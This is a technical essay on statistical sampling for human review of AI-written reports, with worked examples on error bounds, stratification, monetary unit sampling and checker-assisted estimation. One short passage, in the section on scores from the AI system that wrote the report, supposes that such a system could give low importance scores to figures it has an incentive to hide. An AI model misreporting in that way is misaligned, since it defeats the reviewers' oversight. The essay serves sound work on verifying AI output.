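Bańka and Chudziak tested their model on claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of statements that people have labelled as supported by evidence or not. FEVEROUS uses evidence from text and tables, while FEVER uses only text. They used these claims to build artificial reports of 10, 20, 40 or 80 claims each. The reliable reports contained only supported claims, and the unreliable ones contained one, two or five false or unsupported claims. For each combination, they built 1,000 reports of each type and ran 20 random checks on every report, with a prior of 50%.

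Unreliable FEVEROUS reports with two false claims passed five checks 22% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88% of the time when they had 80. The share of passing reports that were reliable (the PVP) fell from 82% to 53%. The share of all reports that passed rose from 61% to 94%, so the pass rate alone would have made the longer reports look better. The results for FEVER were almost identical.

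Increasing the number of checks from three to ten helped, but not enough. In reports with 80 claims, five of them false, the share of unreliable reports that passed fell from 82% to 50%, and the PVP rose from 55% to 67%. When false claims stayed at 20% of all claims as reports got longer, the PVP fell much less, from 82% to 76%.

These experiments confirm the formula, but their design almost guaranteed that result. The simulated reviewers looked up the correct label for each claim, so they never made a mistake and the wording of the claims had no effect. The reports were also random collections of claims, without the clustered errors that AI-written reports can have. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test real AI-written reports or real reviewers.

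Still, adding true claims matters in practice. Suppose a report has 100 wrong figures among 10,000, and the AI system adds an appendix with another 10,000 figures, all correct. The chance that 300 checks find no errors rises from about 5% to 22%, although the system has corrected nothing. The error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, but that doesn't help a reader who never opens the appendix. Reviewers can avoid this problem by drawing a separate sample from the part that people will use.

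When the number of false claims is fixed, reviewers have to check the same share of a report, whatever its length, to keep the PVP constant. With two false claims and a prior of 50%, a PVP of 80% takes 5 checks in a report with 10 claims and 40 in a report with 80. A PVP of 90% takes 7 and 53. In a report with 10,000 figures, two of them wrong, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 for a PVP of 80% and 6,700 for 90%. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that organisations should either do more checks on longer reports or limit their length. For AI-written reports, limiting length seems more realistic, because an AI system can very easily write another thousand figures.

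### Why rare errors are hard to rule out

The lower an AI system's error rate, the more checks reviewers need to confirm it. By the rule of three, they need about 3/p checks that find no errors to show that the error rate is below p. For a very long report, that means 300 checks for a limit of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

A clean sample, one with no errors, is good evidence against an error rate only if that rate would probably have produced at least one error. Suppose reviewers want to know whether a system gets 1% or 0.5% of its figures wrong. With 300 checks, the chance of a clean sample is about 5% if the rate is 1% and 22% if it is 0.5%, so a clean sample is about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are about 74% and 86%, so a clean sample is less than 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate.

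Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this calculation for safety tests, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of an AI model. With 520 test prompts, a clean result favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A single harmful answer is slightly stronger evidence, favouring the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5. When the rates compared are 0.5% and 1%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones, which is also true of spot checks.

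*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) is about measuring calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time is badly calibrated. According to Wang, no method can detect calibration error when the sample size times the error rate is below about 1. Wang's theorems don't concern whether the figures in a report are correct. Calibration is also harder to measure than accuracy. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between models is 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration.

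In a spot check, the sample size times the error rate is the number of wrong figures that reviewers can expect in the sample. They find at least one error about 10% of the time if this number is 0.1, about 63% of the time if it is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3, which is the rule of three. There is no sharp threshold, but 1 is a useful warning line. For 300 checks, it corresponds to an error rate of 0.33%, or 33 wrong figures in 10,000. If a report's error rate is lower than that, more than a third of all samples will contain no errors.

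Measuring a low error rate takes even more checks than showing that it is below a limit. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 figures in the running example are wrong. To estimate that rate with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.1 percentage points, the reviewers would have to check about 5,000 figures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random tests.

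Kim and colleagues also found a way to reduce the number of tests. They gave three small AI models thousands of variants of the same school maths problems, with different names and numbers, and found that the failures clustered. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. They therefore tested more of the variants that were likely to fail, and corrected the estimate for this. This reduced the number of tests by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by less than 4 in another. Their task was easier because a program could generate the problems and mark the answers. Reviewers of a report can use the same method only if they have some indication of which figures are likely to be wrong.

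### Rules such as "check 5%"

Many organisations would find it natural to check a fixed percentage of every report. Such a rule is easy to remember, and longer reports get more checks. But the strength of the conclusion then depends on the length of the report. If reviewers check 5% of the figures and find no errors, the upper bounds are:

| Figures in the report | Figures checked | Upper bound on the error rate |
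|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.06% |

Up to a quarter of the figures in the short report could be wrong. In the longest report, the reviewers check 5,000 figures, although about 300 would have been enough to show that the error rate is below 1%.

Plant inspectors have dealt with the same problem. The IPPC's standard compares inspecting 2% of each shipment with inspecting a random sample of 25 to 29 units, when 10% of the units are infested. In shipments of 100 to 3,000 units, the random samples find the pest about 95% of the time. The 2% rule finds it 19% of the time in a shipment of 100 units and 99.8% of the time in one of 3,000. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) now uses the exact formula to calculate sample sizes for its 16 plant inspection stations, according to its *Risk-Based Sampling*. In a presentation on the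 change, APHIS called percentage sampling "not technically defendable".

Percentage rules have lasted longer in elections, where officials recount the paper ballots in some precincts by hand. In *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007) compared recounting 10% of precincts with recounting 60 precincts when 8% of precincts had miscounts. Recounting 60 precincts found at least one miscount at least 99% of the time, whatever the size of the district. In a district with 100 precincts, the 10% recount did so less than 60% of the time. In a state the size of California, with almost 22,000 precincts, the 10% rule would require officials to recount about 2,200, although 200 would be enough to confirm even a 1% winning margin with 99% probability.

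McCarthy and colleagues also examined a rule that recounts 3% of precincts when the winning margin is 2 points or more, 5% when it is between 1 and 2 points, and 10% when it is smaller. In a district with 500 precincts, the chance of detecting a miscount large enough to change the winner was about 75% for a margin just under 1 point, but below 50% at exactly 1 point, where the rule recounts only 5% of precincts. A cheat could therefore halve the number of recounted precincts by shifting a few more votes. An organisation that checks 10% of "high-risk" reports and 3% of all others would similarly tempt anyone who can influence how a report is classified.

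The audit percentages in election law seem to have little research behind them. MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no studies of fixed-percentage audits and concluded that state laws and practices don't appear to rest on rigorously defended criteria.

A percentage rule keeps the chance of finding at least one of a given number of errors about the same in reports of any size. If reviewers check 5% of the figures, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten errors, whether the report has 1,000 figures or 100,000. The chance reaches 95% only if there are about 58 errors. A percentage is therefore the right kind of rule for reviewers who worry about a handful of serious errors, but 5% is far too low. They would have to check about 26% of the figures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten errors.

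For reviewers who care about the error rate, checking a fixed number of figures works much better than checking a percentage of them, and is as easy to remember.

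## Checking the figures that matter most more often

Suppose a report contains 10,000 figures and its conclusions rest on 40 of them. A simple random sample of 300 gives the headline number in the summary the same 3% chance of selection as the population of a small town in a footnote. The sample will include 1.2 of the 40 on average, and about 30% of the time it will include none. Reviewers can instead always check some figures and give the others different chances of selection. They can still draw conclusions about the whole report if they record each figure's chance of selection and account for it when calculating the results.

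### Figures to check in full

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk. An example is an item whose error could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error in money that the auditor would accept. There is no general rule for the cutoff. EEA Grants' *Sampling Guidance* (2021), written for auditors of a European grant scheme, suggests checking every item that exceeds 2% of total spending, and notes that more cautious auditors use a half or a third of that.

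Reviewers can find the figures that matter most by taking each conclusion and asking which figures would overturn it if they were wrong. These include the inputs to any calculation behind the conclusion. If the report concludes that costs fell by 12%, that conclusion depends on the costs in both years as well as on the 12%. A figure's size is a poor guide to its importance, since a growth rate of 0.8% may matter more than a population of 80 million.

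In the running example, this produces a list of 40 important figures, which leaves 260 checks for the other 9,960. If all 260 are correct, the upper bound is 112 wrong figures among the 9,960. A sample of 300 from the whole report with no errors would have given an upper bound of 97, so checking all 40 important figures raises the bound only slightly. The list has to stay short, because putting 200 figures on it would leave only 100 checks for the others and raise the upper bound to about 3% of the remaining figures.

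Reviewers have to keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose they find two errors among the 40 and one among the 260. The errors among the 40 count only as two, because those figures weren't chosen at random and so don't represent any others. The one error in the random sample stands for 9,960/260, or about 38 wrong figures, which brings the estimate for the whole report to 40. Combining the results would have given three errors in 300 checks, or 1%, and an estimate of 100 wrong figures.

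### Separate samples for different groups

Reviewers can also divide the remaining figures into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. This guarantees that every group appears in the sample, and it can make the estimate more precise if error rates differ between groups.

AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, has an example in which an auditor tests 1,100 customer balances worth $4.25 million. The auditor can tolerate an error of up to $130,000 and checks balances in three groups:

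| Balance | Number | Checked | Share of value checked | Overstatement found | Projected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 5 | 5 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 to $50,000 | 250 | 73 | 29.6% | $6,300 | $21,300 |
| Under $3,000 | 845 | 37 | 5% | $750 | $15,000 |

The auditor divides the error found in each group by the share of the group's value they checked, and adds up the results. The total is $37,300, low enough for the auditor to accept the balances. The $750 error found in the small balances is multiplied by 20 because the auditor checked only a twentieth of their value.

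#### Dividing the checks between groups

The simplest method is to give each group checks in proportion to its size. Optimal allocation, also called Neyman allocation, gives more checks to groups where the results vary more. For a group of N figures with an expected error rate of p, the number of checks should be in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p))

The square root is the standard deviation of the group's results when a wrong figure counts as 1 and a correct one as 0.

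Suppose the AI system calculated 2,000 of the 9,960 figures and copied the rest from sources. In its earlier reports, 5% of the calculated figures and 0.5% of the copied ones were wrong. Proportional allocation gives the calculated figures 52 of the 260 checks, while optimal allocation gives them 114. Under optimal allocation, a calculated figure is only about three times as likely to be checked as a copied one, even though it is ten times as likely to be wrong, because the chance of selection rises roughly with the square root of the error rate.

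If the old error rates still hold, about 140 of the 9,960 figures are wrong. A simple random sample of 260 figures would estimate this number with a standard error of 72. Optimal allocation of the same 260 checks would reduce the standard error to 61, which a simple random sample would need about 360 checks to match. Proportional allocation would reduce it only to 71. When errors are rare, dividing the figures into groups therefore helps little unless reviewers also move checks to the riskier groups.

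The number of checks in each group should also depend on how long each check takes. If checks in one group take four times as long as in the others, that group should get half as many checks, relative to the others, as the formula suggests.

Optimal allocation raises the upper bound, however. If none of the 260 checks finds an error, up to 160 wrong figures could remain, compared with 112 for a simple random sample. Those wrong figures might all be among the copied figures, which reviewers now check less often. Reviewers who mainly want a low upper bound and don't trust the old error rates should stay with proportional allocation.

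EEA Grants recommends at least three to five checks in every group, so that auditors can calculate how much the results vary. Five checks are far too few to find rare errors reliably. If 5% of a group's figures are wrong, five random checks have a 77% chance of finding none of them.

### Monetary unit sampling

Auditors often set each item's chance of selection in proportion to its recorded value. In monetary unit sampling, they draw individual dollars at random and check the whole invoice or balance that each dollar belongs to.

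Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed what was apparently the first version with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it in 1963, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (National Academies Press). They wanted a method that still worked when a sample contained no errors. The usual formula bases the margin of error on how much the errors in the sample vary, so a sample with no errors gives a margin of zero, which makes the auditor's estimate look certain.

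Suppose a company's customers owe it $50 million according to its books, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $1 million. At 95% confidence with no errors expected, the auditor uses a factor of 3.0, the same 3 as in the rule of three. The procedure is:

1. Divide the tolerable misstatement by the factor to get the sampling interval: $1,000,000 / 3.0 = $333,333.
2. Divide the total by the interval to get the number of selections: $50,000,000 / $333,333 = 150.
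3. Pick a random starting point between $1 and $333,333, say $120,000.
4. Add up the balances one by one. Select the balance that contains the 120,000th dollar, then the one that contains the 453,333rd, and so on, adding $333,333 each time.

A balance of $33,333 has a 10% chance of being selected, and every balance of $333,333 or more is certain to be selected. The auditor therefore doesn't need a separate step to identify the items that must all be checked. A very large balance can be selected more than once, so the auditor may have fewer than 150 balances to check.

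Since $1 million is 2% of $50 million, the 150 selections are close to the 148 clean checks needed for the 2% limit in the running example.

Now suppose 149 selections are correct, but one balance recorded at $20,000 should be $12,000. The overstatement is 40% of the recorded amount, a percentage that auditors call the taint. Each selection represents $333,333, so the auditor assumes that 40% of that amount is false too:

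| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projected error | 40% × $333,333 | $133,333 |
| Upper bound if there were no errors | 3.0 × $333,333 | $1,000,000 |
| Addition for the error | 1.75 × $133,333 | $233,333 |
| Upper bound | $1,000,000 + $233,333 | $1,233,333 |

The 1.75 is the difference between the factor for a sample with one error, 4.75, and the factor for a sample with none, 3.0. If there is more than one error, the auditor ranks them by taint. The largest adds 1.75 times its projection, the next 1.55 times and the third 1.46 times.

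The upper bound of about $1.23 million is above the tolerable $1 million, so the account fails, even though the best estimate of the error is only $133,333. The auditor chose the smallest sample that could pass if it contained no errors. The bound was therefore already $1 million before the auditor found anything, and even a taint of 1% would have pushed it over the limit. The auditor has to look further because the sample can't rule out an error of more than $1 million, though it doesn't show that there is one.

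An auditor who expects some errors should take a larger sample from the start. Under AICPA's method, the auditor multiplies the expected error by 1.6 and subtracts the result from the tolerable misstatement before calculating the sampling interval. With an expected error of $150,000, the interval falls to $253,333 and the number of selections rises to about 197. The same 40% taint then gives an upper bound of about $937,000, and the account passes.

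The auditor is certain to check any balance larger than the interval, so the calculation for it is different. If a $500,000 balance is overstated by 40%, the auditor adds the actual $200,000 overstatement, with no allowance for sampling.

#### Understatements and zero values

The method works best when large items have large errors, but the evidence that they do is mixed. National Academies Press describes a study of company accounts in which larger items were more often wrong, but the average error size didn't seem to depend on item size. For customer balances, the median error rate was 2.4% per item and 4.0% per dollar. The accounts came from a collection chosen for having many errors, so these rates are probably higher than usual.

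Understatements are a bigger problem. A balance recorded at $1,000 that should be $300,000 has only a 0.3% chance of selection, compared with 90% if it had been recorded correctly. A balance recorded at zero can't be selected. The upper bound also assumes that no item is overstated by more than its recorded amount, and it doesn't cover understatements. Errors in customer balances are mostly overstatements, but inventory errors go both ways about equally often, and unpaid bills tend to be understated.

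Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, advise auditors to test zero and negative values separately. They consider monetary unit sampling unsuitable for debts, where the main risk is that some are missing. Software can ignore the minus sign on negative values, an option described in PracTools' *Sample sizes for a Monetary Unit Sample in an audit*, but this doesn't help with zeros or with values that are far too small.

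To apply the method to an AI-written report, reviewers need a measure of each figure's importance that doesn't depend on whether the figure is right. If they weight figures by printed amount and the report gives $4 billion as $4 million, the error makes that figure a thousand times less likely to be selected.

### Scoring figures without a money value

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they check survey answers, since they can't call back every company. In *selective editing*, they score each answer and check those with the highest scores. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* (Ilves and Laitila, 2009) gives the usual score as the gap between the reported and expected values, multiplied by the answer's weight in the survey. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) extends this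 to answers that aren't amounts, such as a person's occupation, by multiplying the weight by the probability that the answer is wrong. The paper also points out that selective editing has no generally accepted theory.

One business can give many answers in different units. Thompson (2001) puts the answers on a comparable scale and gives the business the highest of their scores, so that one large error is enough to get the business checked. Averaging the scores could make that error hard to notice among many good answers.

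For a report, the score should measure how much a plausible error in the figure would change a conclusion. Suppose the report concludes that one treatment costs $30 less per patient than another. Reviewers can change each input by 10% and repeat the calculation. If a different number of patients reduces the gap to $12 and a different rent reduces it to $29, the scores are 18 and 1. Where there is no calculation to repeat, somebody has to judge, and a few rough levels are enough:

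| Effect of a plausible error | Score | Figures | Chance of selection | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns a conclusion | Check all | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Noticeably changes a number in a conclusion | 10 | 460 | 15.2% | 70 |
| Changes a table or chart that readers may use | 3 | 1,500 | 4.6% | 68 |
| Changes only background information | 1 | 8,000 | 1.5% | 122 |

The scores of the 9,960 figures in the last three rows add up to 17,100 points. Reviewers can treat the points like dollars, picking a random start and then selecting the figure at every 65.8th point (17,100/260).

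Reviewers may also want to check doubtful figures more often. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the best rule for estimating an average, which is to select each item with a probability proportional to the typical size of the error in its predicted value. If reviewers predict that every figure is correct, a figure's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the probability that it is wrong. A figure that is four times as likely to be wrong should then have twice the chance of selection. To account for importance too, reviewers can multiply this square root by the figure's importance score.

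#### Scores from the AI system that wrote the report

An AI system can score 10,000 figures in minutes, but relying on its scores can leave wrong figures unchecked. A system that has misread a source usually doesn't detect the error, so it will report high confidence in figures that need checking. It may also rate a figure as unimportant because it has misinterpreted how the conclusion depends on it. And if it has an incentive to hide a figure, it can give that figure a low score.

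Li and colleagues tested a version of this. GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation, and gave a confidence score for each label. The researchers selected texts for human labelling in proportion to the doubt indicated by these scores. The scores were often overconfident, which gave some texts a tiny chance of selection, and the resulting estimates were often very imprecise. In a separate test on survey data, a model trained on few examples produced scores so poor that using them was worse than sampling everyone with equal probability.

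Reviewers should set the importance scores themselves or with a separate program that changes the inputs and repeats the calculations. They can raise a figure's score if the AI system flags it as uncertain, but they should never lower a score because the system reports high confidence. An independent automated checker can also score figures, though it makes mistakes too.

### Correcting for unequal chances

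If reviewers check important or doubtful figures more often, the error rate in the sample is no longer a fair estimate of the error rate in the whole report. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each error found as 1 divided by that figure's chance of selection.

Suppose a report has 20 wrong figures, ten with a 50% chance of selection and ten with a 10% chance. On average, the reviewers will find five of the first ten and one of the others. To estimate the total, they count each of the five as 1/0.5 = 2 errors and the one as 1/0.1 = 10, which gives 5 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 20. A single sample may give a higher or lower number, but the estimates are right on average.

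Weighting can change the estimate substantially. Suppose reviewers use the scores in the table above and find three errors in the 260 checks. If all three are in figures with a score of 10, each counts as 6.6 errors and the estimate is about 20 wrong figures. If all three are in background figures, each counts as 65.8 errors and the estimate is about 197. Without weighting, the estimate would be 115 in both cases.

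The example with 20 wrong figures also shows why every figure needs some chance of being selected. If the second ten figures could never be selected, the reviewers would find five errors on average and estimate a total of ten instead of 20, because weighting can't make up for errors that can't enter the sample. Checking only the highest-scoring figures has the same problem, even if the scores are good. Ilves (2025), in *Estimation with probability edited survey data under nonresponse*, notes that selective editing can't be used to estimate the uncertainty of its own results.

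Giving a figure a very small chance of being checked is nearly as bad as giving it none. If a figure with a 0.01% chance is selected and found to be wrong, it counts as 10,000 errors, so that single error would suggest that the whole report is wrong. Nearly every other sample misses such figures, so its estimate is too low. Reviewers should set a minimum chance, such as a third of what the figure would have in a simple random sample.

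Ilves and Laitila propose fixing selective editing by checking the answers with the highest scores, then drawing a random sample from the rest and weighting each sampled answer by the inverse of its probability of selection. They tested this in simulations with 10,000 values, about 40% of which were wrong. When errors went in both directions, selective editing gave biased results, and the bias grew as the scores got worse. Their method removed the bias, but its estimates varied more, and its overall error was larger than selective editing's in all but one comparison. Checking only the highest scores can therefore give a more accurate result, but reviewers who do so cannot tell whether it has.

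### What if the scores are wrong?

Risk scores reflect what the people who made them already worry about. Reviewers who have seen many arithmetic mistakes will give calculated figures high scores. They will rarely check an appendix, even if the AI system has misread a source table there. They will then find mostly arithmetic mistakes, which will seem to confirm the scores, and next time they may check the appendix even less.

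Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS audits some tax returns because they look suspicious, and others at random to estimate how much tax people underpay. Using random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were known, Henderson and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. A model predicted the underpayment on each return and learned from the audits chosen in earlier years.

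| Method | Underpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| 90% highest predictions, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| Random, with higher chances for higher predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax but gave a badly biased estimate. Auditing one return in ten at random removed more than 60% of the bias and reduced the tax found by only about 5%. The method in the third row used inverse-probability weighting and had almost no bias, but its estimates varied about twice as much as those from an all-random sample (a standard deviation of 31% compared with 15%).

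A random share of one tenth was too small to give a good estimate on its own. When Henderson and colleagues used only the 60 random audits a year, the standard deviation was 37%. The random share therefore has to be large enough to use alone, or reviewers have to combine it with the other checks by weighting them.

In the running example, reviewers could draw 130 of the 260 checks uniformly at random from all 9,960 figures and select the other 130 by score. A figure with a score of 10 would then have about a 9% chance of being checked instead of 15%, but background figures would be checked more often. If all 260 checks find no errors, the upper bound is about 144 wrong figures, compared with 195 if reviewers select all 260 by score.

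The right size for the uniform share depends on how good the scores are. Li and colleagues estimate this from items people have already labelled, then choose the mixture that should give the most precise result. Their method stayed close to uniform sampling when few items were labelled and relied more on the scores as that number grew. In their experiments, the mixture was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or the scores alone. For the first report from a new AI system, half seems a reasonable share, and reviewers can reduce it once they have a record of where the errors are.

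The uniform share provides that record because it finds errors regardless of the figures' scores. One report won't be enough, since 130 checks will find only one or two errors if 1% of the figures are wrong. After ten reports, reviewers might have found about 13. If most of these are in figures with low risk scores, the scores are missing a kind of error that the reviewers hadn't thought of.

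## Using automated checkers to direct human checks

An automated checker is a program or AI model that checks figures without a human. It can go through all 10,000 figures in the report, flag the ones that look wrong and pass the rest. It will flag some correct figures and pass some wrong ones, so reviewers need to estimate how often it makes each mistake by checking a random sample of the flagged figures and another of the passed ones.

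Medical researchers have long worked this way, giving everyone a cheap screening test and only some people the expensive definitive one. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the statistics to a 1970 paper on estimating a proportion with an unreliable test and a reliable one. A 1983 paper showed that the results are biased if researchers ignore how the first test determined who got the second, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

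### An example with 400 flagged figures

Suppose the checker flags 400 of the 10,000 figures. The reviewers split their 300 checks equally between the two groups:

| Group | Figures | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 150 | 90 | 240 | 261 |
| Passed | 9,600 | 150 | 1 | 64 | 298 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 91 | 304 | |

In the flagged sample, 60% of the figures are wrong, which suggests 240 wrong figures among the 400 flagged. In the passed sample, one in 150 is wrong, which suggests 64 among the 9,600 that passed. The estimate for the whole report is 304 wrong figures, or about 3%.

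Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the passed figures, because each error found there represents 64 wrong figures, compared with fewer than three for each error in the flagged sample. If the reviewers had found no errors among the passed figures, their estimate for the report would be 240 wrong figures; with two errors, it would be 368. The upper bound for the passed group is 298 wrong figures, almost five times the estimate. If the group contains 64 wrong figures, a sample of 150 will include one on average, which is at the warning threshold taken from *The Verification Tax*.

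Reviewers who check only flagged figures never see this uncertainty. If they used all 300 checks on the flagged group, they would find about 180 errors and estimate a total of 240, with a standard error of only 6. That small standard error is misleading because the estimate leaves out 96% of the report. Checking only flagged figures can also make a bad checker look good. A checker that flags ten absurd figures and passes everything else will be right about all ten, however many other errors it misses.

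Even if the reviewers check all 400 flagged figures and correct every error, about 64 wrong figures will remain. The upper bound is still 298, which is above the limit of 200 in the running example, so they can't yet accept the report. They would need to check about 224 passed figures and find no more than one error to show that fewer than 200 remain.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) measured how many errors remain after humans review the most suspicious items. Three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved maths problems from two collections and scored their own answers. Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest scores would have caught between 8% and 31% of the errors, depending on the model and the collection. Gemma 3, for example, got 6.1% of its school maths answers wrong. The review would have caught 26% of those errors, leaving 4.7% of the unreviewed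 answers wrong. Larger models may judge themselves better, but reviewers can only find out by also checking some answers with higher scores.

#### What the checker adds

The checker is still very useful. If the estimates above are right, a simple random sample of 300 would estimate the number of wrong figures with a standard error of 98. Splitting the same 300 checks equally between flagged and passed figures reduces the standard error to 65. A simple random sample would need about 660 checks to match that.

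Optimal allocation, described in the previous section, improves on an equal split. It would put about 60 checks in the flagged group and 240 in the passed group, lowering the standard error to 55. Most of the 240 checks will only confirm that a figure is correct, but the passed group is so large that a small change in its error rate matters more than a large change in the flagged group's.

Reviewers who also want to correct the report have reason to check more of the flagged figures, because each check has a 60% chance of finding an error. They could check all 400 flagged figures and still sample the passed ones separately. Either way, it makes sense to mix the two groups and hide the checker's verdicts, so that reviewers look equally hard at both.

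### Correcting the checker's count

Reviewers can also draw one random sample from the whole report and use it to correct the checker's count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for research where a machine-learning model makes predictions about every item and humans label only a few. The method makes no assumptions about how the model works.

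Let yᵢ be 1 if figure i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Let fᵢ be the checker's prediction, which is 1 for a flagged figure and 0 for a passed one, or a probability in between. If reviewers check n of the N figures at random, then

estimated wrong figures = (sum of all fᵢ) + (N/n) × (sum of yᵢ − fᵢ over the checked figures)

The first part is the checker's count. The second part measures the checker's mistakes in the sample and projects them onto the whole report.

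For example, suppose the checker flagged 400 of the 10,000 figures. A random sample of 300 contains 15 flagged figures, of which six are correct, and 285 passed figures, of which two are wrong. The checker therefore missed two errors in the sample and raised six false alarms, so the correction is 10,000/300 × (2 − 6), or −133, and the estimate is 267 wrong figures. Scaling up the 11 wrong figures in the sample would give 367, but this is probably too high because the sample contains more flagged figures than the expected 12. The corrected estimate adjusts for that excess.

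The estimate is right on average even if the checker is bad, but a bad checker can make it less precise. With the checker in the running example, the standard error falls from 98 to 85. If the checker had flagged 1,000 figures to catch the same 240 errors, the standard error would rise to 158, and the reviewers would do better to ignore the checker.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the checker's predictions by a weight between 0, which ignores the checker, and 1, which gives the original method. For the checker that flags 400 figures, the best weight is about 0.6, because 60% of its flags are right, and the standard error falls to 72. For the checker that flags 1,000, the best weight is 0.23 and the standard error is 89. In practice, reviewers have to estimate the weight from a sample containing only about nine wrong figures, so they will gain less.

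The checker's predictions also have to be independent of the human checks, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. If reviewers used the 300 results to improve the checker's instructions, ran it again and corrected the new count with the same results, the checker would do better on those 300 figures than on the other 9,700, and the range around the estimate would be too narrow. Reviewers should finalise the checker before they draw the sample, or draw a new sample after changing it.

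### More human checks where the checker is unsure

If the checker gives probabilities instead of simple verdicts, reviewers can check the figures it is unsure about more often. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, call this active inference. If πᵢ is the chance that reviewers check figure i, the estimator becomes

estimated wrong figures = (sum of all fᵢ) + (sum of (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the checked figures)

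It combines the correction above with the inverse-probability weighting from the previous section. To see how it works, suppose the checker gives each of the 400 flagged figures a 50% probability of being wrong and each passed figure 0.2%. The reviewers find the same errors as before:

| Step | Flagged figures | Passed figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the checker's probabilities | 400 × 0.5 = 200 | 9,600 × 0.002 = 19.2 |
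| Chance of selection | 150/400 = 37.5% | 150/9,600 = 1.56% |
| Added for wrong figures | 90 × 0.5/0.375 = 120 | 1 × 0.998/0.0156 = 63.9 |
| Subtracted for correct figures | 60 × 0.5/0.375 = 80 | 149 × 0.002/0.0156 = 19.1 |
| Estimate | 240 | 64 |

The total is 304 again, although the checker's probabilities were too low in both groups. The probabilities cancel out of the estimate because all the figures in a group have the same probability and the same chance of selection. They can improve the estimate only if they differ between figures within a group.

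A common measure of uncertainty for yes-or-no questions is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the checker's probability that a figure is wrong. It is 1 when p is 50%, and 0.02 when p is 1% or 99%. Active inference therefore rarely selects figures that the checker rates as almost certainly wrong for human checking, because checking them would hardly change the estimate. Reviewers who want to correct those figures have to check them separately.

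#### When the checker is sure and wrong

A wrong figure that the checker confidently passes has a tiny chance of selection, which makes the estimate unreliable, as the previous section explained. The mixture of score-based and uniform sampling that Li and colleagues use against this problem sets each item's chance in proportion to

(chance based on the scores)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform chance)^ρ

When ρ is 0, an item's chance of being checked depends only on its score, and when ρ is 1, every item has the same chance. When ρ is 0.5, an item with a 0.03% chance based on its score and a 3% chance under uniform sampling gets a chance of about 0.3%, before rescaling to fit the number of checks.

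To choose ρ, the method uses a first batch of human labels to predict how large the model's errors are for different kinds of items. A small batch gives poor predictions, so the method allows for a certain amount of error in them and picks the ρ that performs best in the worst case. As a result, the method stays close to uniform sampling at first.

The method is guaranteed to do at least as well as uniform sampling only if the sample is large and it estimates ρ well. Users also have to decide how much error in the predictions to allow for, and a bad choice can leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) pursues the same goal by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into selection probabilities.

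It isn't clear that uncertainty scores help much. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès' code on a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower ranges than the original equal mixture of uncertainty-based and uniform sampling, and the pattern was similar on three other datasets.

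#### Rare errors

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on eight datasets, including one with 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The initial model gave 39 of the frauds less than a 1% probability of being fraudulent. When 2.5% of the transactions could be checked, three methods used the model to choose which ones, and their 95% ranges contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time. With uniform sampling, the ranges contained it 92% of the time, whether or not the estimate used the model's predictions.

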